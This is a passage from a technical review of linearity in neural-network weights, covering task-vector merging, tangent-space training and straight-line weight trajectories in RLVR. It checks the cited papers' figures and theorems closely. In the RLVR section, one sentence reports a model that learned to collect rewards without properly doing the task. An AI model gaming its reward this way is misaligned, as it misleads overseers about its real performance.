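| Two, along the path from θA to θM | 0.96 to 0.99 | 1.1 to 3.2 points |
| One, at θ0 | −0.21 to 0.24 | not given |

The exact change is the average of J(x; θA + sΔ)Δ along the path as s goes from 0 to 1. A single derivative at θA treats the slope as constant. The pair of derivatives is taken a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and their average would be exact if the logits followed a parabola. The pair's success suggests that the outputs curve substantially but smoothly between θA and the merge. On merges at strength 0.3, replacing one derivative at the midpoint with four spread along the path raised the cosine from 0.88 to 0.995.

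This helps describe the shape of the network's function but is less useful for evaluating a finished merge. A Jacobian-vector product took about 2.4 times as long as a forward pass in one of their language models. At that rate, two such products would take longer than running the merged model, which gives the exact answer.

### Larger image models and language models

Hidekel and Raviv repeated the comparison on other models, including language models. The language-model experiments were smaller pilots, in which they fine-tuned the models with LoRA, fed them the correct text and recorded their logits.

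| Models | Cosine at the receiving model | Cosine at θ0 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the standard eight tasks | 0.975 | 0.180 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.966 | 0.152 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.924 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa-base, three tasks | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M, five tasks | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B, two ordered pairs | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

Among the CLIP models, the largest, ViT-L/14, did worst with the pre-trained anchor. Post-hoc linearisation had suggested the opposite, with the tangent model recovering most of the fine-tuned accuracy in ViT-L/14. The two results are compatible because post-hoc linearisation concerns τA's coupling with itself, while the anchor result concerns its coupling with τB.

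In the Pythia language models, the derivative at θ0 retained much of the correct direction. RoBERTa's cosine at θ0, however, was as low as CLIP's, although Malladi and colleagues had found kernel behaviour in the same model on several tasks. They fine-tuned it with prompts and few examples, either of which could explain the difference.

The higher Pythia cosines may also be partly due to how the cosine is computed. Adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the cosine if both the forecast and the actual change contain such a shift. Subtracting the average logit change at each position first would remove this effect. The forecast was also of limited practical use. On Pythia-410M it ranked changes in the loss on given text fairly well (0.77) but couldn't predict which freely generated answers would get worse (0.02).

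Experiments on larger language models give some direct evidence about the cross term. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of up to eight billion weights and merged them in pairs. They predicted each merged model's logits by adding the logit changes from the two fine-tuned models to the base model's logits. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the merged model's distance from the base model. This measure ignores logit shifts that are the same for every token.

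On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share was about 10% for code and safety and about 5% for code and mathematics. For small changes, this kind of distance grows with the square of the logit error, so a 10% share corresponds to an error of very roughly a third of the total change. These figures are relative to the effect of both task vectors together, so they can't be compared directly with an error in τB's effect alone.

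The gap between those two pairs also depended on the input. It was about 6 points on code prompts and absent on mathematics prompts. On public code prompts, it fell from 6.9 to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues wrapped the prompts in the template used for fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), traced the drop mostly to a larger denominator. With the template, the task vectors changed the output about 13 times as much, while the cross term did not shrink.

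Zhu also tested whether the cross term causes merges to fail. In merged models whose performance had collapsed, Zhu replaced the internal features with the ones additivity predicts, which removes the cross term. Performance did not recover in the smaller model, and recovered by at most 4% in a model with seven billion weights. The damage in those merges came from the separate effects of the task vectors, which would have been present even in a perfectly additive network.

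### A merging method built on the forecast

Hidekel and Raviv used the forecast to improve existing merges, in a method called LR-Merge. It starts from a merged model and computes the derivative of every task's logits along every task vector, with each vector divided into 13 groups of layers. Holding these derivatives fixed makes the predicted logits linear in the merging coefficients. LR-Merge then searches for coefficients that reproduce the separate fine-tuned models' outputs on unlabelled images. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The method then recomputes the derivatives at the new coefficients and repeats the search once.

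The table shows average accuracy on ViT-B/32 before and after this correction:

| Starting merge | Six tasks | Standard eight tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 87.5% → 90.6% | 80.7% → 82.7% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Iso-C | 88.8% → 91.3% | 83.9% → 85.4% | – |
| Iso-CTS | 88.2% → 91.5% | 84.2% → 86.1% | 73.4% → 79.3% |
| TIES | 77.1% → 86.1% | – | – |

The gain generally grew with the number of tasks, and with two tasks it was negligible. Whether the method helped depended on the anchor. When Hidekel and Raviv computed the derivatives at θ0 and kept everything else the same, the six-task RegMean merge fell from 87.5% to 83.7%, with most of the loss on SVHN. Small forecast errors had mattered little for a single pair at low strength, but here an optimiser was using the forecasts to choose coefficients.

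With the right anchor, the linear approximation did not measurably reduce accuracy. Optimising the same coefficients through the real merged network took the same time and improved RegMean by 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the linear approximation. LR-Merge's advantage is that it can reuse its derivatives. Answering 20 different questions about coefficients or subsets of tasks took about 17 minutes, compared with nearly 20 hours for separate optimisation runs. LR-Merge did not improve AdaRank, a merging method whose results were already close to those of the separate fine-tuned models.

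## Do weights move in a straight line during training, and is that the same thing?

Weights drift in a fairly steady direction during one kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. This drift is different from linearity in the weights, which concerns how the network's outputs respond when the weights change.

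In RLVR, a language model writes several answers to a problem, such as a maths question, and a program checks each final result. Training then makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and the tokens in wrong answers less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame, so training discourages the correct steps in a wrong answer along with the mistake.

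### Fitting a line to every weight

Wang and colleagues took saved checkpoints from RLVR runs and fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation over time that the line accounts for. To test outputs, they had the original model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems and kept that text fixed. They then fitted a line to each token's log-probability across the checkpoints.

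They describe 13 settings, but their table of results lists 12 RLVR runs and one supervised run. The RLVR runs cover three algorithms, with Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and 0.73 to 0.84 for tokens. Tokens whose probability changed a lot, such as "wait" and "but", tended to fit the line best.

The supervised run had a median of only 0.43 for weights. Wang and colleagues say that it used the same base model, but their table lists Qwen2.5-1.5B, which none of the RLVR runs started from. The supervised run's learning rate was also at least 100 times higher. The difference could therefore come from the model, the data, the learning rate or the type of training.

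### How straight is an R² of 0.8?

A high R² is compatible with paths that nobody would call straight:

| How a weight moves during training | R² against training step |
|---|---|
| At constant speed | 1 |
| In proportion to the square root of the step | 0.96 |
| One jump halfway through, and no other movement | 0.75 |
| Settles exponentially, with 92% of the change in the first half | 0.74 |
| A random walk with no trend | 0.44 on average |
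| Settles exponentially, with 95% of the change in the first quarter | 0.42 |

In a random walk, every step is random and independent of the others. The economics paper *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) showed that R² averages around 0.44 for such walks, however long they are. Individual walks vary widely, and about a quarter have an R² above 0.7.

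The supervised run looks very similar, with a median R² of 0.43 and 26% of weights above 0.7. Its weights may have wandered at random or settled quickly, since both would give nearly the same R².

The RLVR results are well above this baseline. In every run, at least 70% of the weights that changed had an R² above 0.7, so most of them probably had a trend. But that doesn't establish that they moved at a constant speed.

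### Why would the path be straight?

Wang and colleagues tested three explanations and rejected them all. The first was that the updates are too small to leave a region where everything looks linear. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Most weights also had an R² above 0.7 in a run with a learning rate ten times higher, which damaged the model's accuracy. The second was that the optimiser, AdamW, smooths the path by averaging successive updates, but plain gradient descent still gave a median R² of 0.81. The third was that earlier supervised training had prepared the model, but a run they describe as starting without any such training had a median of 0.87.

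They think the cause is noise. The reward contains little information about individual tokens, so the effects of rare patterns mostly cancel out over many steps, while the effects of patterns common in successful answers accumulate. Single updates are certainly noisy, since their correlation with the dominant direction of training was below 0.03.

To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, which trains the model to make those tokens less likely. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58. As they increased the noise, R² rose to a peak and then fell.

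This supports their explanation, but reversing signs also slows learning. Reversing 20% of the signs shrinks the average gradient to 60% of its original size. A slower run covers less of the same curve, so it looks straighter. For a weight that settles exponentially, as in the last row of the table, slowing it by a third would raise R² from 0.42 to 0.56. A supervised run with a lower learning rate and no added noise would help separate the two effects.

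Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the expected gradient is approximately

√(p/(1 − p)) · v

where v is the average gradient of the log-probability of successful answers, taken at the starting weights. The direction v is fixed, so the weights should move along a line. The bound on the error grows with the distance from the starting weights.

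The proof assumes lazy training, in which these gradients barely change. This means it assumes the network is nearly linear in its weights, so the straight path it derives can't be evidence for that near-linearity. It also describes the expected gradient, which contains no noise, so it doesn't explain why noise would straighten the path. Even if the direction is fixed, the speed can change, because the factor in front of v rises from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 20% to 80%.

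### One dominant direction

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced the total change RLVR made to each weight matrix with its strongest rank-1 component, a matrix built from two vectors. After they rescaled this component to the size of the full change, the models kept about 99% of their reasoning performance on average. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not show this pattern.

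Rank-1 dominance describes the change in a weight matrix at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't establish whether the weights moved there in a straight line. The change could be rank-1 at every checkpoint while its direction kept turning, and a full-rank change could still grow along a straight line.

Cai and colleagues also report an average R² of 0.914 for the "linear dynamics" of this component, but their regression relates its direction to the model's accuracy, not to the training step. The regression uses thousands of numbers from each of a few checkpoints, so even unrelated random directions would give an R² close to 1.

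Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described its path during training. For most matrices, a linear fit of position along that direction against training step had an R² above 0.98.

A random walk also does well on this test. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a long random walk in very many dimensions has about 60% of its variance along one direction, even though it has no trend. They measured positions from the walk's average. If we measure from the starting point instead, as Wei and colleagues did, the same kind of calculation gives 81%, and the position along that direction has an R² of 0.96 against time. So an R² of 0.98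 is only slightly higher than a random walk would give.

*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) also measured from the starting point and found 68% of the variance along one direction in two Qwen3 models. It concludes that the path is low-dimensional but not exactly straight. The path is less concentrated along one direction than a random walk would be.

The direction may also be less steady when training goes wrong. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction drifted more in a model that learned to collect rewards without doing the task properly than in a model trained cleanly.

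### Predicting later checkpoints

Predicting later steps from earlier ones is a better test than fitting a line to a finished run. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the rank-1 updates at ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have.

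This is the most direct challenge to trajectory linearity, but it is a harsh test because weights don't move far over five checkpoints. Even if a weight moves at a constant speed, a prediction that is off by 11% of its total movement so far would have a negative R².

Most other work tests the predicted model's accuracy, not whether its weights are right. Wang and colleagues extended the line through two checkpoints to a later step. When they used checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked when they extrapolated to around step 900 and declined beyond that.

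Alternating between training and extrapolation worked better over long runs. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. This is the paper's headline speedup of 6.1 times. A more cautious schedule needed 900 real steps to reach 40%, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

Wei and colleagues extrapolated along each matrix's dominant direction. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems:

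| Model | Before RLVR | After 500 real steps | Steps observed | Extrapolated to step 500 | Extrapolated to step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 50 | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 125 | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 50 | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 125 | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 50 | 84.7% | 22.7% |
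| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 125 | 87.5% | 85.6% |

Extrapolating to step 500 came within four points of real training every time, but at step 1,000, two of the six extrapolated models were worse than before RLVR. Observing more steps prevented the collapse in Qwen3-8B but made it much worse in Qwen3-4B, so there is no obvious rule for how far ahead extrapolation is reliable.

Matching real training at step 500 is also easier than it sounds, because most of the improvement comes early. When the extrapolation used 75 observed steps, the smallest model's predicted accuracy was already 67.8% at step 100 and rose only 3.8 points over the next 400 steps. Still, extending a random walk would not keep improving the model, so these results are better evidence of a real trend than any of the R² values.

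It remains unclear whether a curve would predict better than a line. Chen and colleagues trained a nonlinear predictor that beat two linear methods on all four of their models. But Wei and colleagues found no consistent advantage when they replaced their line with a neural network.

### From a straight path to linear outputs

Path linearity follows if the weights and the outputs both change at exactly constant rates, as the first section explained. Wang and colleagues measured both, but good linear fits to the two are not enough to establish path linearity.

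Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and grows with the square root of the training step, while an output grows in proportion to the step. Straight-line fits against the step give R² values of 0.96 for the weight and 1 for the output, higher than almost all those measured for single weights or tokens. But the output is proportional to w², so when the weight has covered half its distance, the output has made only a quarter of its change. The tangent model at the starting weights is even less accurate. It predicts that the output will never change, because the slope of w² is zero at w = 0.

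The output can also be exactly linear in the weight when neither changes linearly with the training step. This happens, for example, if both grow with the square root of the step. Linearity in the weights depends on how the output changes with distance along the path, so plotting the output against the training step adds an unnecessary complication.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that bears on the network more directly. A layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W has two things changing at once, because training also changes the earlier layers that produce x. If both change steadily over k steps, the output is

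(W0 + kΔW)(x0 + kΔx) = W0x0 + k(ΔWx0 + W0Δx) + k²ΔWΔx

The last term is the same kind of product that makes a stack of linear layers nonlinear in its weights. In a representative layer, they found this term was small compared with the linear terms, and most of the change in output came from the changed input. This suggests that RLVR changed that layer's output almost linearly, though this analysis leaves out the activation functions and attention.

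RLVR also seems to move the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues found that supervised updates were 10 to 100 times larger. By the Taylor argument, a shorter move should make the tangent model's relative error smaller if the curvature along the two moves is similar. The shorter move is a better reason than the straight path to expect RLVR to be close to linear in the weights.

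We can check this by extrapolating from two checkpoints, either extending the line through their weights and running the resulting model, or extending the line through their logits. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods give the same result if the network is linear in its weights. Wang and colleagues found that extrapolated logits could beat ordinary training by an average of 1.9 points on four benchmarks. But when Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on their three models, extrapolating the logits was 3.6 to 5.5 points less accurate on MATH than extrapolating the weights. So the networks were not linear that far beyond the observed checkpoints, even though extending the line through the weights still produced a good model.

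## Can training make a network more linear, and what does that cost?

Training the tangent model instead of the network itself produces a model that is exactly linear in its weights. This doubles or triples the computation. Accuracy falls slightly on tasks close to the pre-training data and heavily on some others. Methods that need less computation keep the ordinary network and restrict which weights change, or how far. Some of them produce models that merge better, but there is little direct evidence that those models are more linear.

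### Training inside the tangent model

Post-hoc linearisation puts a finished task vector into the tangent model. Tangent-space training looks for the task vector τ that works best there. The optimiser adjusts τ, while θ0 and the Jacobian stay fixed. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network at θ0 and compute the Jacobian-vector product J(x; θ0)τ in the same forward pass.
2. Add the two results to get the output, then compute the loss and its gradient e with respect to that output.
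3. Backpropagate e through the network at θ0, which gives J(x; θ0)ᵀe, the gradient with respect to τ.
4. Update τ.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues include a PyTorch wrapper of about 30 lines that turns any network into its tangent model. They estimate that each gradient takes about twice as long to compute as in ordinary training and needs about twice the memory. The resulting task vector is suited to the tangent model, and adding it to the original network's weights gives a different function. Users therefore have to keep running the tangent model after training, which takes two to three times the usual computation.

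In return, tangent linearity, path linearity and additivity across tasks hold exactly for the tangent model's outputs. The usual losses are also convex in τ, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The tangent model is limited because it is a linear regression whose features are the gradients at θ0, so it can reweight those features but not learn new ones. This is why lazy training from random weights did so badly in Chizat and colleagues' experiments. Gradients at pre-trained weights are much better features, but they may still lack something a new task needs.

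### Closing the accuracy gap

Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, in *LQF* (2021), made an early attempt to bring tangent-space training up to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. They started from a ResNet-50 image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and changed three things:

- They used squared error in place of cross-entropy. The tangent model's output sums the effects of tens of millions of weights and can easily become huge. Cross-entropy then saturates, and in practice only the last layer learns.
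- They replaced ReLU with Leaky-ReLU, which has a small slope below zero. A ReLU unit that is off at θ0 has no gradient, and in the tangent model it never gets one.
- They rescaled each step with K-FAC, an approximation of the loss's curvature, so that steep and flat directions learn at similar speeds.

The third change matters because the tangent model's curvature stays fixed. In one network, the most curved direction was about 1,480 times as curved as the least curved at the start of training. Ordinary training reduced this ratio to about 180, but a tangent model keeps its starting ratio.

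Here are the test errors on seven of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Earlier tangent-space training | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, objects | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| MIT-67, indoor scenes | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| CUB-200, birds | 19.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
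| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 47.3% |
| Aircraft | 14.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 54.2% |

Across all ten datasets, the median increase in error over ordinary fine-tuning was 12% for LQF and 47% for the earlier method. Squared error contributed most of the improvement, followed by K-FAC.

Results vary widely around the median. LQF nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on everyday objects and scenes, but makes almost three times as many errors on cars. Achille and colleagues attribute this to the distance between those tasks and ImageNet, which fits the argument about κ in the second section. LQF's error also depends on the features used. When they summarised the last layer by its covariance instead of its average, the error fell to 17.1% on birds, level with ordinary fine-tuning using the same summary (17.0%). On cars it fell to 16.3%, still well above ordinary fine-tuning's 9.1%.

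With only a few training images per class, LQF usually beat ordinary fine-tuning. Linearity may not be the only reason, because LQF used squared error while the ordinary networks used cross-entropy. Achille and colleagues found that squared error improves ordinary training too, especially on small datasets.

Linearity has benefits besides accuracy. With LQF, one learning rate worked almost equally well for every task. When new images arrived in 30 batches, continuing LQF from its previous weights stayed close to the accuracy of retraining from scratch, whereas ordinary fine-tuning fell behind. A formula can estimate how the model's predictions would change if one training image were removed.

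### Adding and subtracting tangent-trained task vectors

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained CLIP's vision transformers in the tangent space on their eight image tasks, with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning. The single-task figures below are rough estimates, calculated as in the sixth section. The last two columns give the accuracy on a task after they subtracted its vector, so lower is better.

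| Model | Training | One task (estimate) | Eight tasks added | One task subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 93% | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | Tangent | 90% | 76.5% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 94% | 75.5% | 19.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Tangent | 95% | 81.3% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 96% | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Tangent | 95% | 88.5% | 7.9% |

Tangent-space training lowered single-task accuracy only slightly and made the merged models 3 to 6 points more accurate. Subtraction also lowered accuracy on the target task further, with about the same ImageNet accuracy afterwards. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained in the same way as CLIP, tangent-space training raised the merged accuracy from 79.1% to 81.1%.

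Tangent-space training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a ViT-B/16 that had learned from ImageNet labels instead of captions. Adding the weight changes from the eight tasks gave 41.8% accuracy with tangent-space training and 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The tangent models kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy (66.1% compared with 52.2%), but that accuracy was lower to begin with, about 63% by the same rough estimate.

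The 54.9% merged accuracy and the 52.2% share of accuracy kept after merging can't both be right. The share kept is the merged accuracy divided by the single-task accuracy, which is at most 100%, so it can't be lower than the merged accuracy. If the two figures are swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 95% on single tasks, which is plausible. Either way, tangent-space training produced a less accurate merged model here because the tangent model couldn't learn the individual tasks well enough.

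### Linearising or training fewer weights

Linearising only part of the network takes less computation than linearising all of it. Tang, Shen and colleagues proposed linearising just the adapters, the small modules that methods such as LoRA add to a frozen model, so that the Jacobian covers only the adapters' weights.

For standard LoRA, this has a curious consequence. LoRA's correction is the product BA, and training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values A0. To first order, changing both matrices gives

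BA ≈ B·A0

because any change in A multiplies a B of zero. So if the tangent is taken at the start of training, A has no effect and only B can learn. Ordinary LoRA can adjust both matrices, and the tangent version gives up that freedom as well as the network's own curvature.

Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Linear Layers Only Is a Simple yet Effective Way*, avoid the tangent model altogether. They fine-tune the ordinary network but change only four weight matrices in each attention block: the query, key, value and output matrices. The finished model costs no more to run than the original. The table shows the accuracy after adding eight tasks:

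| Model | Ordinary | Tangent-space, their runs | Attention matrices only | Tangent-space, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 70.0% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% | 88.5% |

Jin and colleagues beat their own tangent-space runs on all three models, but beat the original tangent-space results only on the smallest. They came close on the other two, which is still impressive for an ordinary network.

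They conclude that training only these matrices puts the model in a linear regime, but their evidence is merged accuracy and how little the tasks interfere, neither of which tests linearity. Their mathematical argument treats the whole image model as linear, with a gradient equal to its input. A real attention block multiplies the outputs of its query and key matrices and passes the result through a softmax, so changing both matrices produces a cross term even though each matrix alone is a linear layer. The frozen MLPs also consist mostly of linear layers, so "linear layers only" describes the method poorly.

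Fine-tuning only the attention layers could still make the network more linear, because fewer of the weights that multiply each other change at once. Dai and colleagues also found that Llama-2's attention blocks had lower Non-linearity Scores than its MLPs. Putting the attention-only task vectors into the tangent model at θ0 would directly test whether the restriction makes the network more linear.

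### Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues keep the ordinary network but discourage it from moving far. They add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = squared error on the task + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

Each step follows the task's gradient and then pulls the weights back towards θ0 by an amount proportional to λ, but only when the pull wouldn't raise the task loss to first order. The paper's first theorem shows that, with this rule and very small steps, the training error never increases.

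Write E for the training error at θ0, L for the most that the outputs can change per unit of weight movement, and M for how fast the gradients can change. Their second theorem limits how far the weights have moved after training for time t, with a constant penalty:

‖θ_t − θ0‖ ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without a penalty, this limit grows in proportion to t. With one, it never exceeds 2LE/λ.

The third theorem concerns linearity. It limits the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a tangent model trained separately for the same time:

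gap ≤ 2L²E · (4ME/λ + 1) · [t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ]

The last factor keeps growing with t, so the bound on the gap grows without limit even though the distance stays bounded. Neither model's training error ever exceeds E, so the gap on the training data can't be more than 2E, and the bound provides no information once it passes that value.

As λ grows, the bound approaches 2L²Et rather than zero, because the proof trains the tangent model without the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the two models diverge, and the "+1" accounts for this. If the network were exactly linear, M would be zero and the two models would be identical when trained without the penalty, but the bound would still be positive with it. Training both models with the same penalty would be a fairer comparison.

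Their fourth theorem gives a penalty strong enough to keep the weights permanently within a radius r of θ0, where the smoothness assumptions hold:

λ ≥ 2LE/r

A weaker penalty guarantees this only for a limited time. Even with the stronger penalty, the bound on the gap grows in proportion to t.

They tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 (film reviews) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical):

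| Penalty λ | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% |
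| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The penalty reliably reduces the distance, and accuracy holds for penalties up to about 10. But the gap doesn't fall steadily as the penalty grows. On SST-2, every penalty from 0.1 to 2 produced a larger gap than no penalty at all. On CoLA, every penalty reduced the gap, but larger penalties didn't always reduce it more.

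If the gap were mostly the error of a Taylor expansion, it should shrink with the square of the distance. The strongest penalty on SST-2 cut the distance by a factor of 8.6, so the gap would then have shrunk by a factor of about 74, but it fell by only 39%. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, most likely that the two models are trained separately and end up at different weights. LoRA may also contribute, because these experiments linearize the model in LoRA's matrices A and B, whose product is nonlinear even if the network is linear in the combined weights.

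It is also unclear whether the gap fell relative to the change fine-tuning made. A strong penalty keeps the outputs close to the pre-trained ones, so the absolute gap can shrink without the network becoming more linear in a useful sense.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to check the smoothness assumption, using random weights up to a distance of 0.17 from θ0. However, they measured how much the output changes with the input, while the theorems concern how much it changes with the weights.

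Their remaining theorems assume that the tangent model is accurate and use its kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will fit the data. The fifth gives upper and lower bounds on the training error. The ratio between these bounds is the square of the kernel's condition number, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest after adding a small constant to both. In one CoLA experiment the condition number was 11,618, so the bounds differ by a factor of over 100 million. The sixth and seventh theorems extend this to choosing which layers to train.

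In practice, the condition number predicted which tasks would have higher accuracy better than it predicted which layers to train. When only the key matrices of three layers were trained, accuracy was higher on datasets with lower condition numbers, without exception across the four. On IMDb reviews, however, training different matrices changed the condition number from 10 to 5,899 but changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

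### Penalising interference

Two methods from 2026 try to stop tasks from disturbing one another. Exact linearity doesn't prevent this. In the tangent model, adding task B's vector at strength α changes the output on one of task A's inputs by αJ(x; θ0)τB. Porrello and colleagues penalise the average squared size of this change:

α² · τBᵀ G_A τB, where G_A is the average of J(x; θ0)ᵀJ(x; θ0) over task A's inputs

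Whoever holds task A's data can compute G_A once and share it, so the people training task B don't need to see that data. But G_A is very large. A single 768 × 768 weight matrix has about 590,000 weights, so its part of G_A would have 350 billion entries. Porrello and colleagues approximate that part by two small matrices with 1.2 million entries in total, using K-FAC, the method LQF used for its training steps. They also combine the matrices from different tasks so that storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

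For example, in the model f = w1x1 + w2x2, suppose task A uses the input (1, 0) and task B uses (0.6, 0.8). To raise B's output by 1, ordinary training moves the weights by (0.6, 0.8), which also raises A's output by 0.6. A strong penalty would favour moving them by (0, 1.25), which raises B's output by 1 and leaves A's unchanged. The model is exactly linear in both cases. The second task vector avoids interference but is 25% longer, so this penalty can conflict with a penalty on distance.

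Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for adding and subtracting tasks, and say their merged models are insensitive to the merging coefficient. They also tried the penalty in ordinary networks, where the formula is only approximate. Hidekel and Raviv's results give some reason for caution there, because the derivative at θ0 poorly predicted how one task vector changes another CLIP model's outputs.

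Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, encourage the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal. Their theory starts from an ideal network that uses separate columns of its weight matrices for separate tasks. If the tangent model is accurate, adding one task's vector to this network doesn't change its outputs on another task's inputs. They prove that such a network would also have orthogonal groups of columns, so they encourage orthogonality in the hope of getting some of the same separation.

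As evidence, they report that the columns in a pre-trained CLIP model are nearly all at about 90° to one another. But the angle between two random columns with 768 entries is also usually within about 2° of 90°, so this finding needs a comparison with an untrained network.

Orthogonal columns within each update also don't guarantee that two tasks' updates differ. If both updates are the same multiple of the identity matrix, each has orthogonal columns, but the two task vectors are identical. Liu and colleagues report that their method consistently improves several forms of task arithmetic, so it may well work, but why it works is less clear than the theory suggests.

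### Does linearity itself improve merging?

Two separate problems can damage a merge. On one of task A's inputs, adding task B's vector at full strength changes the output by

f(x; θ0 + τA + τB) − f(x; θ0 + τA) = ΔfB(x) + cross term

The first term, ΔfB(x), is interference, the change that B's vector would make to the pre-trained model's output on A's input. The cross term is the departure from additivity, and it is zero if the network is linear in its weights. We can measure both terms in an ordinary network by running it at θ0, θ0 + τA, θ0 + τB and θ0 + τA + τB.

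The CLIP results allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the share of single-task accuracy that survived adding all eight tasks:

| Model | Ordinary task vectors, real network | The same vectors, tangent model | Tangent-trained vectors, tangent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.5% | 81.9% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.8% | 90.0% | 93.5% |

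The models in the second column of results have no cross term, but their task vectors were trained the same way as those in the first. The share improved for every model, which is some evidence that linearity helps. That evidence is limited because the tangent model also changes the interference term and starts from a much lower single-task accuracy.

The second and third columns both describe exactly linear models, so linearity can't explain the difference between them. Nor can it explain why merged accuracy for ViT-B/32 is 57.1% with ordinary task vectors and 76.5% with tangent-trained ones. Most of that gap arises because tangent training learns each task better before merging.

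Even the best ViT-B/32 result loses about 15% of its single-task accuracy. With no cross term, that loss must come from interference or from shrinking the task vectors to limit interference. In language models, Zhu found that removing the cross term barely helped merges that had already collapsed.

So reduced interference is probably the more important reason that these methods merge better. Linearity still makes interference much easier to control. In a tangent model, one matrix per task, computed at θ0, gives the average squared disturbance from any task vector at any strength, whereas in an ordinary network that matrix would change as the weights move.
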